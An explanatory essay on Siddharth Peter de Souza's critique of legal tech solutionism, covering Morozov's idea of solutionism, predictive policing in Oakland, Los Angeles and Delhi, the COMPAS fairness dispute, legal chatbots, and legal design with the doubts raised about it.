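# Siddharth Peter de Souza's critique of legal tech solutionism

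## Siddharth Peter de Souza and the idea of solutionism in law

Siddharth Peter de Souza is a legal scholar who argues that courts, governments and law firms too often adopt technology as a generic answer to social and institutional barriers. He calls this legal tech solutionism. To correct it, he proposes legal design, which applies designers' methods (user research, prototyping and testing) to legal documents, services and systems so that they work for the people who have to use them. He makes this case most fully in *The Spread of Legal Tech Solutionism and the Need for Legal Design* (2022), where he objects to "generic and often ad hoc solutions to fundamental barriers to access to justice".

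Siddharth Peter de Souza clerked at the High Court of Delhi, advised the United Nations Development Programme and the International Development Law Organization on digital systems, and joined the University of Warwick as Assistant Professor in AI and Society in January 2025, according to the university's *Siddharth de Souza (Assistant Professor)*. Before that, he worked at Tilburg University in the Netherlands as a researcher on the Global Data Justice project, which the European Research Council funded from March 2018 to February 2023, according to Tilburg's *Global Data Justice*. He also founded Justice Adda, a law and design venture that aims to build legal literacy in India. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Justice Adda* describes a team committed to using design and technology to lower the barriers people meet when they deal with the law, so de Souza does not object to digital tools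 as such.

De Souza makes a related critique of rule-of-law indicators, the scores that international bodies use to compare legal systems. These scores influence how much aid a country receives and which reforms donors recommend. In *Designing Indicators for a Plural Legal World*, the book that grew out of his doctorate, he imagines an indicator built from the number of pending cases, the number of judges per head, the speed of decisions and the judiciary's budget. Policymakers who rely on such a score learn how institutions run but little about whether people's grievances are addressed. They also miss much of what happens under legal pluralism, where state courts and non-state forums operate side by side, each with its own rules and claim to authority. De Souza examines six sets of indicators, including the World Justice Project's Rule of Law Index, and proposes to measure from the bottom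 up, beginning with how people settle their disputes.

Most of the argument about indicators also applies to software. A tool that shortens a court's queue addresses the court's problem, which may or may not be the litigant's. De Souza had this concern well before he wrote about legal tech. He titled his 2018 review of four books on law and society, three of them about the anthropology of law, *Towards a User-centered Engagement with Law*.

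The Tilburg project added a suspicion of technical remedies. Researchers on data justice ask who gains and who loses when institutions collect data about people and act on it. According to *Advancing Data Justice Research and Practice*, earlier work on data ethics had concentrated on building technical solutions to potential harms, and scholars at Tilburg and at Cardiff University's Data Justice Lab led the move beyond it. In *Decolonial Data Law and Governance* (2024), de Souza, Mukiri Smith and Taylor regard the privacy-protecting technology offered by Apple and Google as a technical solution that fits the companies' business models and hides the commercial logic of surveillance. They wrote this after the legal tech article, but the two texts share the premise that what looks like a technical fault may be a relation of power.

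### Legal tech and access to justice

Legal tech is software and digital services used to do, deliver or manage legal work. De Souza and Spohr survey a wide range of it in *Technology, Innovation and Access to Justice*. Law firms use programs such as Kira and Luminance to analyse contracts. Litigators use e-discovery software to search the many documents in a lawsuit. Predictive tools estimate how a case will end; one model forecast US Supreme Court decisions with more than 70 per cent accuracy, better than expert analysts. In British Columbia, people with a dispute can use the online Civil Resolution Tribunal to work out what kind of legal problem they have, read the relevant law and go through guided dispute resolution before a formal tribunal process begins.

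Most of these products serve lawyers first. A firm that reviews contracts in half the time benefits, and its clients may too if the fee falls, but the software doesn't guarantee that it will. De Souza and Spohr complain that scholars and policymakers have given much more attention to technology in commercial law than to what it does for ordinary citizens with legal problems.

Access to justice is people's practical ability to understand their rights and get a fair resolution of a legal problem, in court or elsewhere. De Souza and Spohr list several obstacles: cost, distance, not knowing what one is entitled to, courts without enough staff or money, and statutes too complex for a lay person to use. The legal problems are mostly routine ones about rent, inheritance, divorce, domestic violence or work.

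In 2019, a task force of UN member states, civil society groups and international organisations estimated that 5.1 billion people lacked meaningful access to justice. De Souza reports the breakdown at the start of his book on indicators, and it matters more for his argument than the total. At least 253 million people live in extreme injustice, such as statelessness or modern slavery. About 1.5 billion have a dispute or a criminal matter they cannot resolve. More than 4.5 billion lack things like a legal identity, secure title to land or formal employment, and so miss the opportunities that the law provides. Many people must belong to more than one group, since the groups add up to more than 5.1 billion. An online court might help many of the 1.5 billion, but it is hard to see what it would do for a farmer with no title to the land or a worker with no contract to enforce.

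### Morozov's solutionism

The term "solutionism", which de Souza applies to law, comes from Evgeny Morozov, a Belarus-born writer on technology and politics. Morozov borrowed it from architecture and urban planning, where it was a pejorative term for showy, narrow-minded answers to complicated problems, and applied it to Silicon Valley in his 2013 book *To Save Everything, Click Here*. In an excerpt printed in the Canadian magazine Policy Options, he defines solutionism as the ideology behind attempts to recast complex social situations as "neatly defined problems with definite, computable solutions". He argues that solutionists presume what the problem is when they should investigate it.

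The clearest example comes from a talk he gave that spring, Carnegie Council's *To Save Everything, Click Here* (2013). Google had released an app that recorded how far its users walked each month and compared the figure with the previous month's. A government worried about obesity might welcome the app because it costs the state almost nothing. But people may walk little because they have nowhere to go except the mall and the highway, and counting their steps will not build a pavement. The app leaves residents to adjust to the town as it is, whereas officials who first asked why people do not walk might end up changing the town.

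Morozov also worries that cheap fixes compete with expensive reforms and tend to win where administrators are short of money, even if they solve a smaller problem. He saw this happening in higher education, where online courses offered the prospect of more graduates per dollar but put at risk the personal teaching that he thought universities were for. Responsibility also shifts to the citizen. In *The Folly of Technological Solutionism*, he told the anthropologist Natasha Dow Schüll that he was content to lump all self-improvement apps together when they drew attention away from laws regulating industry, because they all regulate the citizen and leave the citizen's surroundings alone.

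Morozov's position differs from plain opposition to technology. He says he does not advocate inaction, and he accepts that climate change and obesity are important and urgent. He also grants that a solutionist's product may work as promised, but he objects that by the time the problem is "solved" it has turned into another problem. He offers no general rule about when to use an algorithm. He told Schüll that the right questions depend on the domain, and that one has to know something about the particular case. He even keeps a safe with a timed lock at home for his phone and internet cable. When Schüll suggested that the safe was a perfect example of what he attacks, he partly agreed, saying that it let him work but did nothing about the companies that made it necessary.

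The technology columnist Farhad Manjoo (2013) soon replied to Morozov's book in a piece also titled *To Save Everything, Click Here*, fairly objecting that it gave little evidence of actual harm. One of Morozov's examples was a "smart" kitchen with cameras that would correct a cook's mistakes. Manjoo found that it was a doctoral student's robotics experiment, which nobody was selling or planning to install. He wrote that Morozov repeatedly believed marketers' claims and then became alarmed by them. Schüll raised a similar point about people who track their own health data, whom Morozov had judged by their manifestos. Morozov conceded that spending time with them would have given him a subtler account.

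This objection has less force in law, because officials were already using some of the tools. De Souza can point to a crime-prediction app that the Delhi police used and to risk scores that courts in the United States consulted at sentencing. But de Souza, like Morozov, still needs evidence about real users.

### What changes when the subject is law

Somebody facing eviction or a criminal charge cannot reject the court's software the way they could delete a step counter they disliked, and they may never see the program that matters most to the outcome. So the people with the most at stake in a legal tool are often the least able to reject it. Many of Morozov's silly gadgets failed in the market, but the market offers these people little protection from a bad legal tool.

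De Souza bases his argument on two features of justice that have no real counterpart in a fitness app. One is the old maxim that justice must be done and be seen to be done. The parties and the public have to be able to follow how a decision was reached if they are to accept it. If a court adopted a system that reached the right result in half the time, but in a way no litigant could understand, it would be more efficient but would still fall short as a court. De Souza worries that once firms break legal services into separate products, each sold on speed or price, nobody will be responsible for making sure that justice is seen to be done.

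The other feature is that the state is accountable for justice. When a ministry buys software for its courts, the supplier takes on part of a public function without the public duties attached to it, and the judges come to depend on a company they did not choose and cannot easily replace. De Souza's immediate example is a 2021 debate in India over whether justice is a service that must remain a sovereign function. Supporters of opening it to private providers expected lower costs and greater efficiency. He replies that they had hardly discussed what would happen to the public values that go with a public court.

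De Souza does not adopt all of Morozov's argument. Morozov holds that many supposed problems are not problems, and that inefficiency and ambiguity are often virtues. This could support a defence of slow courts, since much legal delay exists to give each side time to answer, but de Souza does not make that defence. He calls administrative bottlenecks, procedural gaps and the training of judges important challenges, and objects to how technologists address them. His critique of solutionism is therefore milder than Morozov's and arguably easier to defend to a litigant who has waited ten years for a judgment.

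### From the edited volume to the 2022 article

De Souza's earlier writing on legal tech was much more hopeful. The volume he edited with Maximilian Spohr brought together judges, academics, practitioners and entrepreneurs from countries including Brazil, Nigeria, India and Germany. Its four parts cover the private sector, government, civil society and legal education. In their introduction, de Souza and Spohr write warmly about start-ups with a social purpose: DoNotPay, which began by helping British motorists contest parking tickets; Haqdarshak, an Indian platform that community advisers use to check which state benefits a person can claim; and a Brazilian app for women facing domestic or sexual violence.

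They also propose asking whether such a product increases the agency of the justice user, meaning the person who has to deal with the legal system, whether it improved that person's outcome and helped to settle the dispute, and whether its makers can adapt it as users' needs become clearer. A tool could do very well commercially and still fail all of these tests. The editors also draw on a study by the Engine Room, a group that advises civil society on technology, which found that digital tools supplement in-person support but do not replace it.

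Near the end of the introduction, de Souza and Spohr warn that without a supporting infrastructure the field will be left with "techno-fixes" that have no long-term impact. This anticipates de Souza's later critique, but the remedy is different. In the introduction, the editors call for money, regulation that leaves room for experiment, and collaboration between sectors, and they devote a paragraph to how to scale innovation up. By 2022, de Souza was writing that legal tech needed to leave behind a "productivity, efficiency and scale theatre". He had stopped treating growth as a sign of progress and begun to ask whether the developers had understood the problem.

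The pandemic overtook the first text and shaped the second. Courts moved hearings online, lawyers worked from home, and the sellers of legal software had a captive market. De Souza criticises institutions in this period for often going digital without considering whether people had an internet connection, knew how to use the technology or could take part. He presented a paper on the subject at a symposium on algorithms, law and society at HEC Paris, a French business school, in December 2021, and the *European Journal of Risk Regulation* published it on 11 May 2022.

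OpenAI released ChatGPT about six months later, so the legal tech in the article is mostly software built for a single task, such as automating a contract, reviewing documents or predicting an outcome. It does not include general chatbots that will answer almost any legal question in plain language, and that a tenant can consult without going to a lawyer or a court.

The article is a conceptual argument. De Souza names a pattern, illustrates it with previously published cases, and uses other published examples to develop a design framework. He reports no new data. The cases can show that the pattern exists and how it causes harm, but not how common it is, because he does not count the projects that fit his description or compare them with projects that worked. The "spread" in his title is a judgement about where the field was heading.

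## His case against technical fixes

De Souza describes a pattern with several steps, although he does not set them out as a sequence. Developers and buyers judge legal tech by productivity, cost and scale. They look for problems that suit those measures, such as a long queue or a slow contract review, and restate harder problems in the same terms. The restated problems leave out the people who cannot use the system or who lose out because of it, so nobody designs for them. The finished tool relies on the records and habits of an unequal institution and reproduces the inequality.

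One of De Souza's examples is the terms and conditions of Amazon's Kindle. In 2017 the Australian consumer group Choice hired an actor to read all 73,198 words, which took nine hours. A software firm might restate the problem as customers hesitating before they accept, and design a nudge to hurry them along. De Souza would ask why Amazon wrote such a document and whom it benefits.

In *Dispelling the Digital Enchantment*, another legal scholar, Yeung (2023), describes the same omission across digital policy and calls it the "no ill effects" doctrine. Hardly anyone claims outright that a technology has no side effects, but its promoters don't mention them. Her account is an insider's observation, drawn from her own experience of high-level policy discussions.

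De Souza groups together several harms that each need their own evidence. People are excluded when they lack the internet connection or skill to use a digital service. Bias occurs when a tool treats some groups worse than others. Accountability suffers when people subject to a decision cannot find out how the system works or who answers for it. Courts also become dependent on private suppliers, and he worries about this particularly in India.

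The remaining harm is technology theatre. Sean McDonald, who writes about data governance, uses the term for technology that makes people feel a government is solving a problem when it is not. De Souza thinks this describes predictive policing and risk scoring, because officials who buy crime forecasts can avoid discussing why people commit crimes.

The Delhi Police provide a clearer example than any he gives. The Comptroller and Auditor General of India reported in *CAG’s Performance Audit report on Manpower and Logistics Management in Delhi Police* (2020) that the force spent about 1.85 million rupees developing Himmat Plus, a safety app for women, and 68.2 million publicising it and its predecessor. People installed the two apps about 166,000 times and uninstalled them about 132,000 times, leaving about 34,000 users in May 2019. These figures suggest theatre, though they do not prove that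 the police neglected women's safety in other ways.

### Predictive policing in Oakland and Los Angeles

His main evidence of bias comes from the United States. Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, asked what would happen if police in Oakland, California, fed their records of drug crime into a program that forecasts where crime will occur. They used an algorithm that PredPol, one of the largest American vendors, had published. The program divides a city into squares and estimates a crime rate for each one from the type, place and time of past crimes. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, give the formula for a single square:

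λ(t) = μ + Σ θω·e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

Here λ(t) is the expected rate of crime at time t, and μ is the square's baseline rate. Each earlier crime, at time tᵢ, adds a temporary increase. θ sets the size of the increase, and ω sets how fast it fades. A square with many recent crime records therefore gets a high forecast, and the police patrol it the next day.

Records of drug crime depend heavily on where officers look. To get an independent measure, Lum and Isaac combined a national survey of drug use with a statistical model of Oakland's population. They estimated that drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city, but two largely non-white, low-income areas had about 200 times more drug arrests than the rest of Oakland. When Lum and Isaac ran the algorithm for each day of 2011, it flagged those same areas. Police who followed it would have targeted black residents at roughly twice the rate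 of white residents, although the two groups used drugs at about the same rate.

Lum and Isaac then added a feedback loop. They assumed that officers would find 20 per cent more crime wherever the program sent them, and they entered the extra crimes into the next day's data. The gap between the forecasts for the targeted squares and those for the others kept growing.

No officer in Oakland patrolled using these forecasts. The 20 per cent was an assumption, as was the idea that people commit drug crimes where they live, which Lum acknowledges in *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias* (2016), a summary for the Human Rights Data Analysis Group. The simulation shows only how a program with no racial data can still reproduce racially skewed policing, but De Souza writes as if the algorithm had sent police to black neighbourhoods.

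Brantingham and colleagues reply that most such programs use crimes reported by the public, such as burglary and car theft, rather than drug arrests. To see what happens when programs use those reports, they re-examined a randomised trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, officers received a map with twenty boxes to patrol, each 500 feet square. Either the algorithm or a human analyst, selected at random, had chosen the boxes, and the officers did not know which.

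The proportions of black, Latino and white people among those arrested did not differ significantly between days when the algorithm chose the patrol areas and days when analysts did. Officers made about twice as many arrests in the algorithm's areas, but more crime occurred there, and arrests per crime were similar or lower. Brantingham and colleagues could not tell whether the arrests were biased under both methods. They also warned that pessimism might be justified if a program used data on arrests or discretionary crimes, as in Lum and Isaac's simulation.

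Unlike the Oakland study, the trial compared software with the analysts it would replace, a comparison missing from de Souza's article. It found no added racial disparity in arrests. Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021) note that researchers affiliated with PredPol carried out the analysis, and that it does not show that victims' reports are free of bias. The Markup (2021), a news organisation, later examined PredPol's actual forecasts for 38 cities and counties and found that they fell disproportionately on low-income, Black and Latino neighbourhoods. Those forecasts may partly reflect where people report crime, so the finding does not show how much of the disparity is unfair.

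Several cities had dropped or banned predictive policing software before de Souza's article came out. Los Angeles stopped using PredPol in spring 2020 and Santa Cruz banned predictive policing that June, according to *Five Ethical Challenges Facing Data-Driven Policing*. Oakland's council voted unanimously for a ban in January 2021. This history is in tension with his claim that these technologies replace debate, since years of local opposition helped to end the software's use in Los Angeles. In Chicago, the interviews in *Evidence of What, for Whom?* (2024) show people using evidence of a crime-prediction tool's bias to reopen the argument about what causes crime.

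### Delhi's crime maps

The Indian case is closer to de Souza's own work. In 2015 the Delhi Police and a branch of the Indian space agency began developing the Crime Mapping, Analytics and Predictive System (CMAPS) to map crime hotspots and analyse suspects. Vidushi Marda, a researcher on technology and rights, and Shivangi Narayan, then a doctoral student, studied the system's data in *Data in New Delhi's Predictive Policing System* (2020).

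Vidushi Marda's team had hoped to see datasets, models and results. In Analytics India Magazine's *In Conversation With Vidushi Marda, Senior Programme Officer at ARTICLE-19*, she explains that they decided to start earlier, with how officers create and collect the data. They observed the division that mapped hotspots by hand, because its work was to form the basis for CMAPS. Their study is qualitative research on an institution, so it doesn't give an error rate or count the people wrongly targeted.

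Marda and Narayan identify three kinds of bias:

- Historical bias comes from the past practices that shaped the records. De Souza mentions categories inherited from colonial police registers. In The Polis Project's *Predictive policing and the construction of the criminal*, Narayan writes that Dalit men (from castes once treated as untouchable) and Muslim men from slums are over-represented in police lists of "habitual offenders" and "bad characters".
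- Representation bias arises when the data give a distorted picture of who lives and offends where. Police call takers told Narayan that people in "posh areas" did not ring the emergency number, while the poor rang it constantly.
- Measurement bias enters when staff turn an event into a data point. Call takers choose the category of crime, and their assumptions about the caller can affect the choice. The location database also handled temporary settlements badly, because their addresses are not standardised.

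In a conversation described in The Polis Project, Narayan pointed out to a policeman that the "Muslim areas" he blamed for crime looked free of it on his own maps. The policeman answered, "What would they have to steal in their own areas?" He kept his prejudice even though the map contradicted it, so removing bias from the data would not have helped much there. This supports de Souza's view that the trouble lies in the institution, but it also means that the software was not the source of the harm.

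CMAPS may have had little effect. India's auditor reported in September 2020 that the system was working below expectations, that the police had abandoned its planned objectives and that its usefulness was questionable. De Souza, writing later, describes Marda and Narayan's work as a study of the police's predictive app and does not mention the audit. The audit strengthens his case on theatre but weakens his case on bias, since an app that officers barely use cannot direct many patrols.

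The idea of predicting crime has outlasted the app. Sriram, Sinha and Choudhary (2026), in *Predictive Hotspot Mapping for Data-driven Crime Prediction*, built a new model with the Delhi Police and wrote that the force had still not fully exploited prediction. They used emergency calls about street crime from October 2019 to March 2021. Fewer than 15 per cent of such calls become formal complaints, so the calls give a fuller record than complaints do, though call takers still produce that record. Sriram and colleagues found that some temples, markets and metro stations the police thought dangerous were not, while other places deserved more patrols. De Souza's account barely allows for this kind of benefit. The model also lets officers add their own judgement to the forecast, which could bring back the assumptions that Narayan recorded. The published test used simulated input from officers,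 so it is not yet known whether real officers' input would have this effect.

Outsiders will find predictive policing systems hard to check. *Tracing The Rise of Predictive Policing in India*, a survey by the digital rights group SFLC.in, reports that Indian authorities have often refused requests for information about them, sometimes on grounds of commercial confidence. These refusals bear on De Souza's worries about both accountability and private suppliers, because a supplier's trade secret can prevent citizens from examining a public decision.

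### COMPAS and two meanings of fairness

COMPAS is a commercial risk score for criminal defendants, ranging from 1 to 10. In *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (2016), the news organisation ProPublica compared the scores of 7,214 defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their records over the next two years. It counted a score of 5 or more as higher risk and a new arrest as reoffending. Among defendants who did not reoffend, 45 per cent of black people and 23 per cent of white people had higher-risk scores. Among those who did, 28 per cent of black people and 48 per cent of white people had low-risk scores.

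De Souza presents COMPAS as a sentencing tool. Some courts consulted it at sentencing, but Broward County mainly used it to decide whom to release before trial, and ProPublica's figures come from that stage. He also blames bias in historical police data, an explanation ProPublica did not test.

Northpointe (now equivant), the company behind COMPAS, rejected the charge of bias in its *Response to ProPublica*. It argued that under a fair score, defendants with equal scores should reoffend at equal rates, whatever their race. COMPAS came close on ProPublica's own figures, which showed that 63 per cent of black defendants and 59 per cent of white defendants with higher-risk scores reoffended. ProPublica answered that the score looks different to defendants it wrongly marks as future criminals.

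Both sides had calculated correctly. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) and *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) proved that a risk score generally cannot have both kinds of fairness when groups reoffend at different rates. An invented example with 100 people in each group shows why.

| | Group A | Group B |
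|---|---|---|
| Rated high risk | 75 | 25 |
| Of these, reoffend | 45 (60%) | 15 (60%) |
| Rated low risk | 25 | 75 |
| Of these, reoffend | 5 (20%) | 15 (20%) |
| All who reoffend | 50 | 30 |
| Non-reoffenders rated high risk | 30 of 50 (60%) | 10 of 70 (14%) |
| Reoffenders rated low risk | 5 of 50 (10%) | 15 of 30 (50%) |

A high-risk rating means a 60 per cent chance of reoffending in both groups, so the score passes Northpointe's test. Yet a person in Group A who will not reoffend is about four times as likely to receive that rating as a person in Group B who will not reoffend. A court could even out these errors by using a different cut-off for each group, but the same rating would then mean a different chance of reoffending in each group. The conflict disappears if the groups reoffend at the same rate or the predictions are perfect, and neither is likely.

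De Souza leaves out Northpointe's reply and the proofs, although both were several years old when he wrote. Including them would have given him a good argument. A court has to decide which error matters more, and better software can't make that decision for it, so this is a very clear example of a problem that lacks a purely computable solution.

The reoffending rates are also open to question. ProPublica counted arrests because nobody has a complete record of crimes. If police arrest black people more readily for the same conduct, some of the difference between the groups comes from policing, and a score that predicts arrests accurately would reproduce that part of the difference. The Florida data cannot show how large that part is. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) corrects a mistake in how ProPublica assembled its data. The correction lowers the overall reoffending rate from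 45.1 to 36.2 per cent but hardly changes the false positive and false negative rates, which are the basis for the charge of bias.

### From policing to commercial legal services

All three cases concern policing or criminal courts, where the state can detain people. A patrol map is not legal work in the ordinary sense. Much of the software de Souza criticizes is for contracts, document review and law-firm management, so his evidence covers only a small part of the field.

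The lesson about records does apply to programs that predict the outcome of lawsuits from past judgments, because they will pick up any unfairness in those judgments. If lawyers use such a program to refuse claims that look weak, some kinds of claimant may stop reaching court, and later judgments will contain even fewer of their successes. That would resemble the loop in Oakland. The risk is plausible, but none of de Souza's cases tests it.

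De Souza's critique applies less directly to contract software. When a company's lawyers use a program to review a supply agreement, they remain responsible to their client, who can complain or go elsewhere. The more serious concern is for the people on the other side, such as customers and employees, who may receive one-sided terms faster and in greater numbers. The Kindle experiment shows that companies already wrote unreadable terms, but not that legal tech made them worse. De Souza's diagnosis is well supported as a warning about tools that public authorities apply to people, but it is closer to a hypothesis for commercial legal services.

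### Chatbots that people choose for themselves

A tenant who asks a general-purpose chatbot about an eviction notice can ignore the answer, which reverses the usual arrangement. No ministry chose the tool, and the tenant is unlikely to care most about the court's productivity. The chatbot also addresses one of the barriers de Souza lists, people's ignorance of their rights.

Members of the public seem ready to rely on legal advice from chatbots. *Objection Overruled!* (Schneiders, Seabrooke, Krook and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 288 people in total. When participants did not know who had written a piece of legal advice, they were more willing to act on a chatbot's advice than on a lawyer's. In a separate experiment, participants could tell the two kinds of text apart better than chance. The experiments measured willingness to act, and participants had no real dispute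 at stake, so the results are little evidence of whether people with real disputes end up better off.

Leaving quality to the user's choice has a weakness. People can drop a tool they find confusing, but they may keep one whose answers are clear and sound confident but are wrong. The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, of court decisions about material invented by AI. By the end of 2025 it held hundreds of entries, many involving people without lawyers. These cases show that the person who used the chatbot answers to the judge when it fails. They can't show how often chatbots mislead people, since nobody counts the litigants whom chatbots help.

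Accountability therefore remains a problem, but in a different form. The defendant with a COMPAS score needs to know why a court relied on it, whereas the tenant chose to rely on the chatbot, usually without the professional duties and insurance that come with a lawyer's advice. Bias may persist too, for example if the chatbot gives worse answers to tenants in Delhi than to tenants in New York, and neither group would easily notice.

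The objection about exclusion is weaker when people use chatbots privately, because someone who cannot use one loses a source of help but can still get a hearing. The objection about dependence on a supplier is also weaker while people can switch between products, but it would regain its force if courts began to assume that every litigant had a chatbot. Technology theatre is something a government does, so private use does not qualify. A ministry that cut legal aid and pointed to free chatbots as the replacement would fit McDonald's definition well.

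Being able to choose whether to use a legal tool also protects only the person making the choice. A landlord can use a chatbot to draft fifty eviction claims in an afternoon, and the tenants who receive them have no say in that decision.

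## Legal design as the remedy, and the doubts about it

Legal designers, as de Souza describes them, start with people and their problems and put off choosing a product. His method has four phases. In immersion, designers find out what users of a legal document or service need and what gets in their way. In framing, they use those findings to define the problem. In ideation, they collect many possible answers without settling on one. In iteration, they try out a version, ask for feedback and revise it.

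Legal design comes mostly from design thinking, a general problem-solving method that the consultancy IDEO made popular in business. Legal designers add lawyers' questions about rights, rules and risks. In de Souza's account, they can work on the "front end" of a legal system, which people see and use, or on the "back end", its rules and procedures.

The Kindle terms show why framing matters. A designer asks why Amazon wrote them that way, not how to get customers to accept them. De Souza takes the example no further, but in the other phases designers could ask Kindle buyers what they want to know before they pay, perhaps whether they can lend a book or get a refund. They could then draft a one-page summary, a set of icons and a much shorter contract, and test each version by asking readers what they had just agreed to.

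At that point they would need Amazon's consent. De Souza himself argues that dense terms protect one party, and a company that benefits from them has little reason to adopt the version its customers understand best.

### Three levels of design

De Souza wants legal tech to learn from design at three levels. One is usability, which concerns whether people can work out what a document lets them do and how to do it. His example is the Contract Design Pattern Library, a collection of layouts for people who draft contracts. One layout, called "swimlanes", gives each party a column for its rights and duties and puts shared duties between the columns. A buyer can then find the duties that are hers alone by reading down one column.

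De Souza cites research by Stefania Passera, one of the library's creators, who found that readers understand diagrams better than prose and engage with them more. He gives no figures, and the article he cites is about bureaucratic instructions for civil servants. They read official documents as part of their job, so the article is weaker evidence about how a tenant would read a lease.

The next level is collaboration and community, where users help to build the product. De Souza's example is *Learned Hands*, a game that Stanford Legal Design Lab began building with Suffolk University's law school in autumn 2018. Players read Reddit posts about people's troubles and vote on whether each one involves a particular type of legal problem, such as housing or family law. The votes train software to spot legal issues in everyday language. ABA Journal's *New game lets players train AI to spot legal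 issues* gave the number of questions as 75,000. Lawyers have traditionally drawn up the categories of legal problems, and De Souza values the game because he thinks it lets the way ordinary people describe their problems shape the algorithm.

He pairs the game with the Design Justice Network's principles, which are more demanding. They centre the process on the people a design affects, rank the community's role above the designer's, and treat the designer as a facilitator.

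The third level is designing for many worlds, a phrase de Souza takes from the anthropologist Arturo Escobar, who argues that design can help build a world in which many worlds fit. For legal tech, this means not assuming that a product suited to one country or community will work in another. In South Africa, the commercial attorney Robert de Rooy draws up contracts in comic form for fruit pickers and farm workers. The pictures show the work, the hours, the pay, how long the job lasts and what happens in a dispute. Both sides sign the comic, which is legally binding. A worker who reads poorly can check the terms without relying on the employer to explain them.

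De Souza contrasts the comics with a technical interface that would only have made contracting faster. But de Rooy has since developed an application to deliver the comics digitally and on a larger scale, according to the contributor notes in Ducato, Strowel and Marique's collection *Design(s) for Law* (2024). De Souza distrusts scale in legal tech, but here it would mean that more workers understand what they sign.

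None of his examples comes from Justice Adda, the venture he founded, so the article does not show how he has used the method himself.

### Users and affected people

Comic Contracts suit de Souza's theory because the worker both reads the contract and has to live by it. In the cases behind his diagnosis, the user and the person who bears the consequences are different people. Police officers use crime maps and judges use risk scores, while the residents and defendants affected may never operate these tools. Designers who studied officers' needs carefully could produce a map that officers found quick and clear, but patrols would still go to the same streets. A better display would not correct a biased COMPAS score either, and it might lead judges to trust the score more.

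De Souza seems aware of this gap. He quotes Sasha Costanza-Chock, a trans scholar of design, on airport scanners in the United States. The security agent has to select "male" or "female" before the scan, and whichever the agent picks, the machine flags Costanza-Chock's body as a possible threat. The agent is the user and the passenger is the affected person. In his conclusion, de Souza says that legal tech must account for both. But his four phases refer to "end users", and a team that followed them exactly could improve the agent's screen without speaking to a passenger.

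It is also doubtful whether Learned Hands counts as co-design, in which designers work with the people who will use a product or feel its effects. The people on Reddit were describing their own troubles, and the labs used their words as material. It is unclear whether the players are ordinary people. Stanford Legal Design Lab says on the game's site that the game is meant for lawyers, law students and others with legal expertise, and offers to track their pro bono hours. The partners describe the game as open to more people. Suffolk University's *Mobile Game Improves Access to Justice* (2019) says that the game asks both lawyers and non-lawyers to label questions. Rickard (2019), in *How Artificial Intelligence Could Improve Access to Legal Information*, written for the Pew Charitable Trusts, which funded the game, welcomes players from a variety of backgrounds.

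Even lay players sort the stories into lawyers' categories, such as housing, family law and bankruptcy, and the software learns to translate everyday speech into them. That could be very useful to a tenant who doesn't realise her problem is a legal one, but she has had no say in the design.

*Exploring the Dimensions of Participation in Legal Design* (Toivonen and de Francisco Vela, 2024) applies a seven-rung scale to legal design, ranking projects by how much participants decide, from passivity and supplying information at the bottom to self-development at the top. The Reddit authors belong on the bottom two rungs. Entutela, a Colombian tool for drafting a *tutela*, a petition people can use to defend their fundamental rights without a lawyer, ranks much higher. Its designers at the University of the Andes tested it with citizens, law students, lawyers and judges, and people used an early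 version to create more than 100 petitions in four months. The design team still kept control of the decisions.

De Souza's best reply is that these objections mostly concern usability, while his other two levels concern who decides. If the residents of a heavily patrolled neighbourhood led the design process, they might reject the crime map and ask for street lights or a youth club. The method doesn't require them to choose software, and one of his own examples involves no software. The law firm Hogan Lovells hired IDEO to improve its annual staff reviews, which had become rigid and often out of date. IDEO replaced them with Pathways, a system in which junior lawyers ask colleagues for ten-minute conversations every quarter.

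This reply addresses the charge that legal design only tidies up interfaces, but not the question of authority, because a police force can consult residents and still buy the map over their objections. The Design Justice Network's principles cover whom designers should listen to, but they don't give residents a veto. A veto requires something like the ban that Oakland's city council passed in 2021.

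### Design thinking as another fix

Some people in the field suspect that legal design has the same fault as the technology de Souza criticises. In a chapter of *Design(s) for Law*, Couronne, Savin, de Clippele and colleagues (2024), two lawyers and two designers, argue that a method built around the user tends to produce small improvements to what already exists, because it focuses on one person with one "pain point" and does not examine the surrounding system. Morozov objected to step-counting apps for much the same reason.

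They also find little political ambition in French legal design. Most of the professional work presented deals with nondisclosure agreements, company contracts, compliance and internal processes. An employee may understand a redesigned nondisclosure agreement perfectly and still have no choice about signing it. Pathways is open to a similar complaint, since it may have made Hogan Lovells a better place to work, but it is hard to see what it did for access to justice.

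Much legal design work is not shown publicly, so outsiders can't judge it. Couronne and colleagues complain that French practitioners talk a great deal about legal design but show very little of it, usually citing confidentiality. Morgan and Allbon (2021), in *Is law really that special?*, mention a similar case outside France, in which the law firm Linklaters announced a redesigned job offer letter with a picture too blurred to read.

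Couronne and colleagues base their account largely on professional events in France and their own experience, so it doesn't establish how common these faults are elsewhere. They also recommend a project of their own, Les Surligneurs, a media outlet that checks politicians' statements against the law. Its founders built it from their own idea of what public debate needed, without first consulting users. Like de Souza, Couronne and colleagues want designers to question the system, but they disagree with de Souza about whose judgement should guide designers. They conclude from the project that designers should have a view about what is desirable, while de Souza wants the designer to become a facilitator.

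A simpler problem is that hardly anyone checks whether legal design works. Lupica and Grant (2021) support reform, and Lupica directs a law and innovation lab, but in *Will human-centred Legal Design improve civil justice systems?* they find that courts and legal aid bodies are adopting the method much faster than researchers are evaluating it.

One of their examples is the civil tribunal in the Australian state of Victoria, which used design principles to rebuild its online application form. The tribunal reported that the time needed to complete an application fell from an hour and a half to 47 minutes, and that the share of people who finished rose from 10 to 50 per cent. If those figures are right, the form is a real improvement, but they don't show whether the extra applicants had good claims, won them or collected any money. Counting completed forms also measures efficiency, a standard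 that de Souza thinks legal tech relies on too much.

Lupica and Grant set out what a proper test would involve. Evaluators would first study the process, including whether the service reached the people it was for, what got in their way and what it cost. They would then study outcomes, including who benefited and whether anyone was worse off. To be confident that the service caused any difference in outcomes, they would randomly assign people to receive it or not, since people who choose a self-help tool may be more literate or determined than those who don't.

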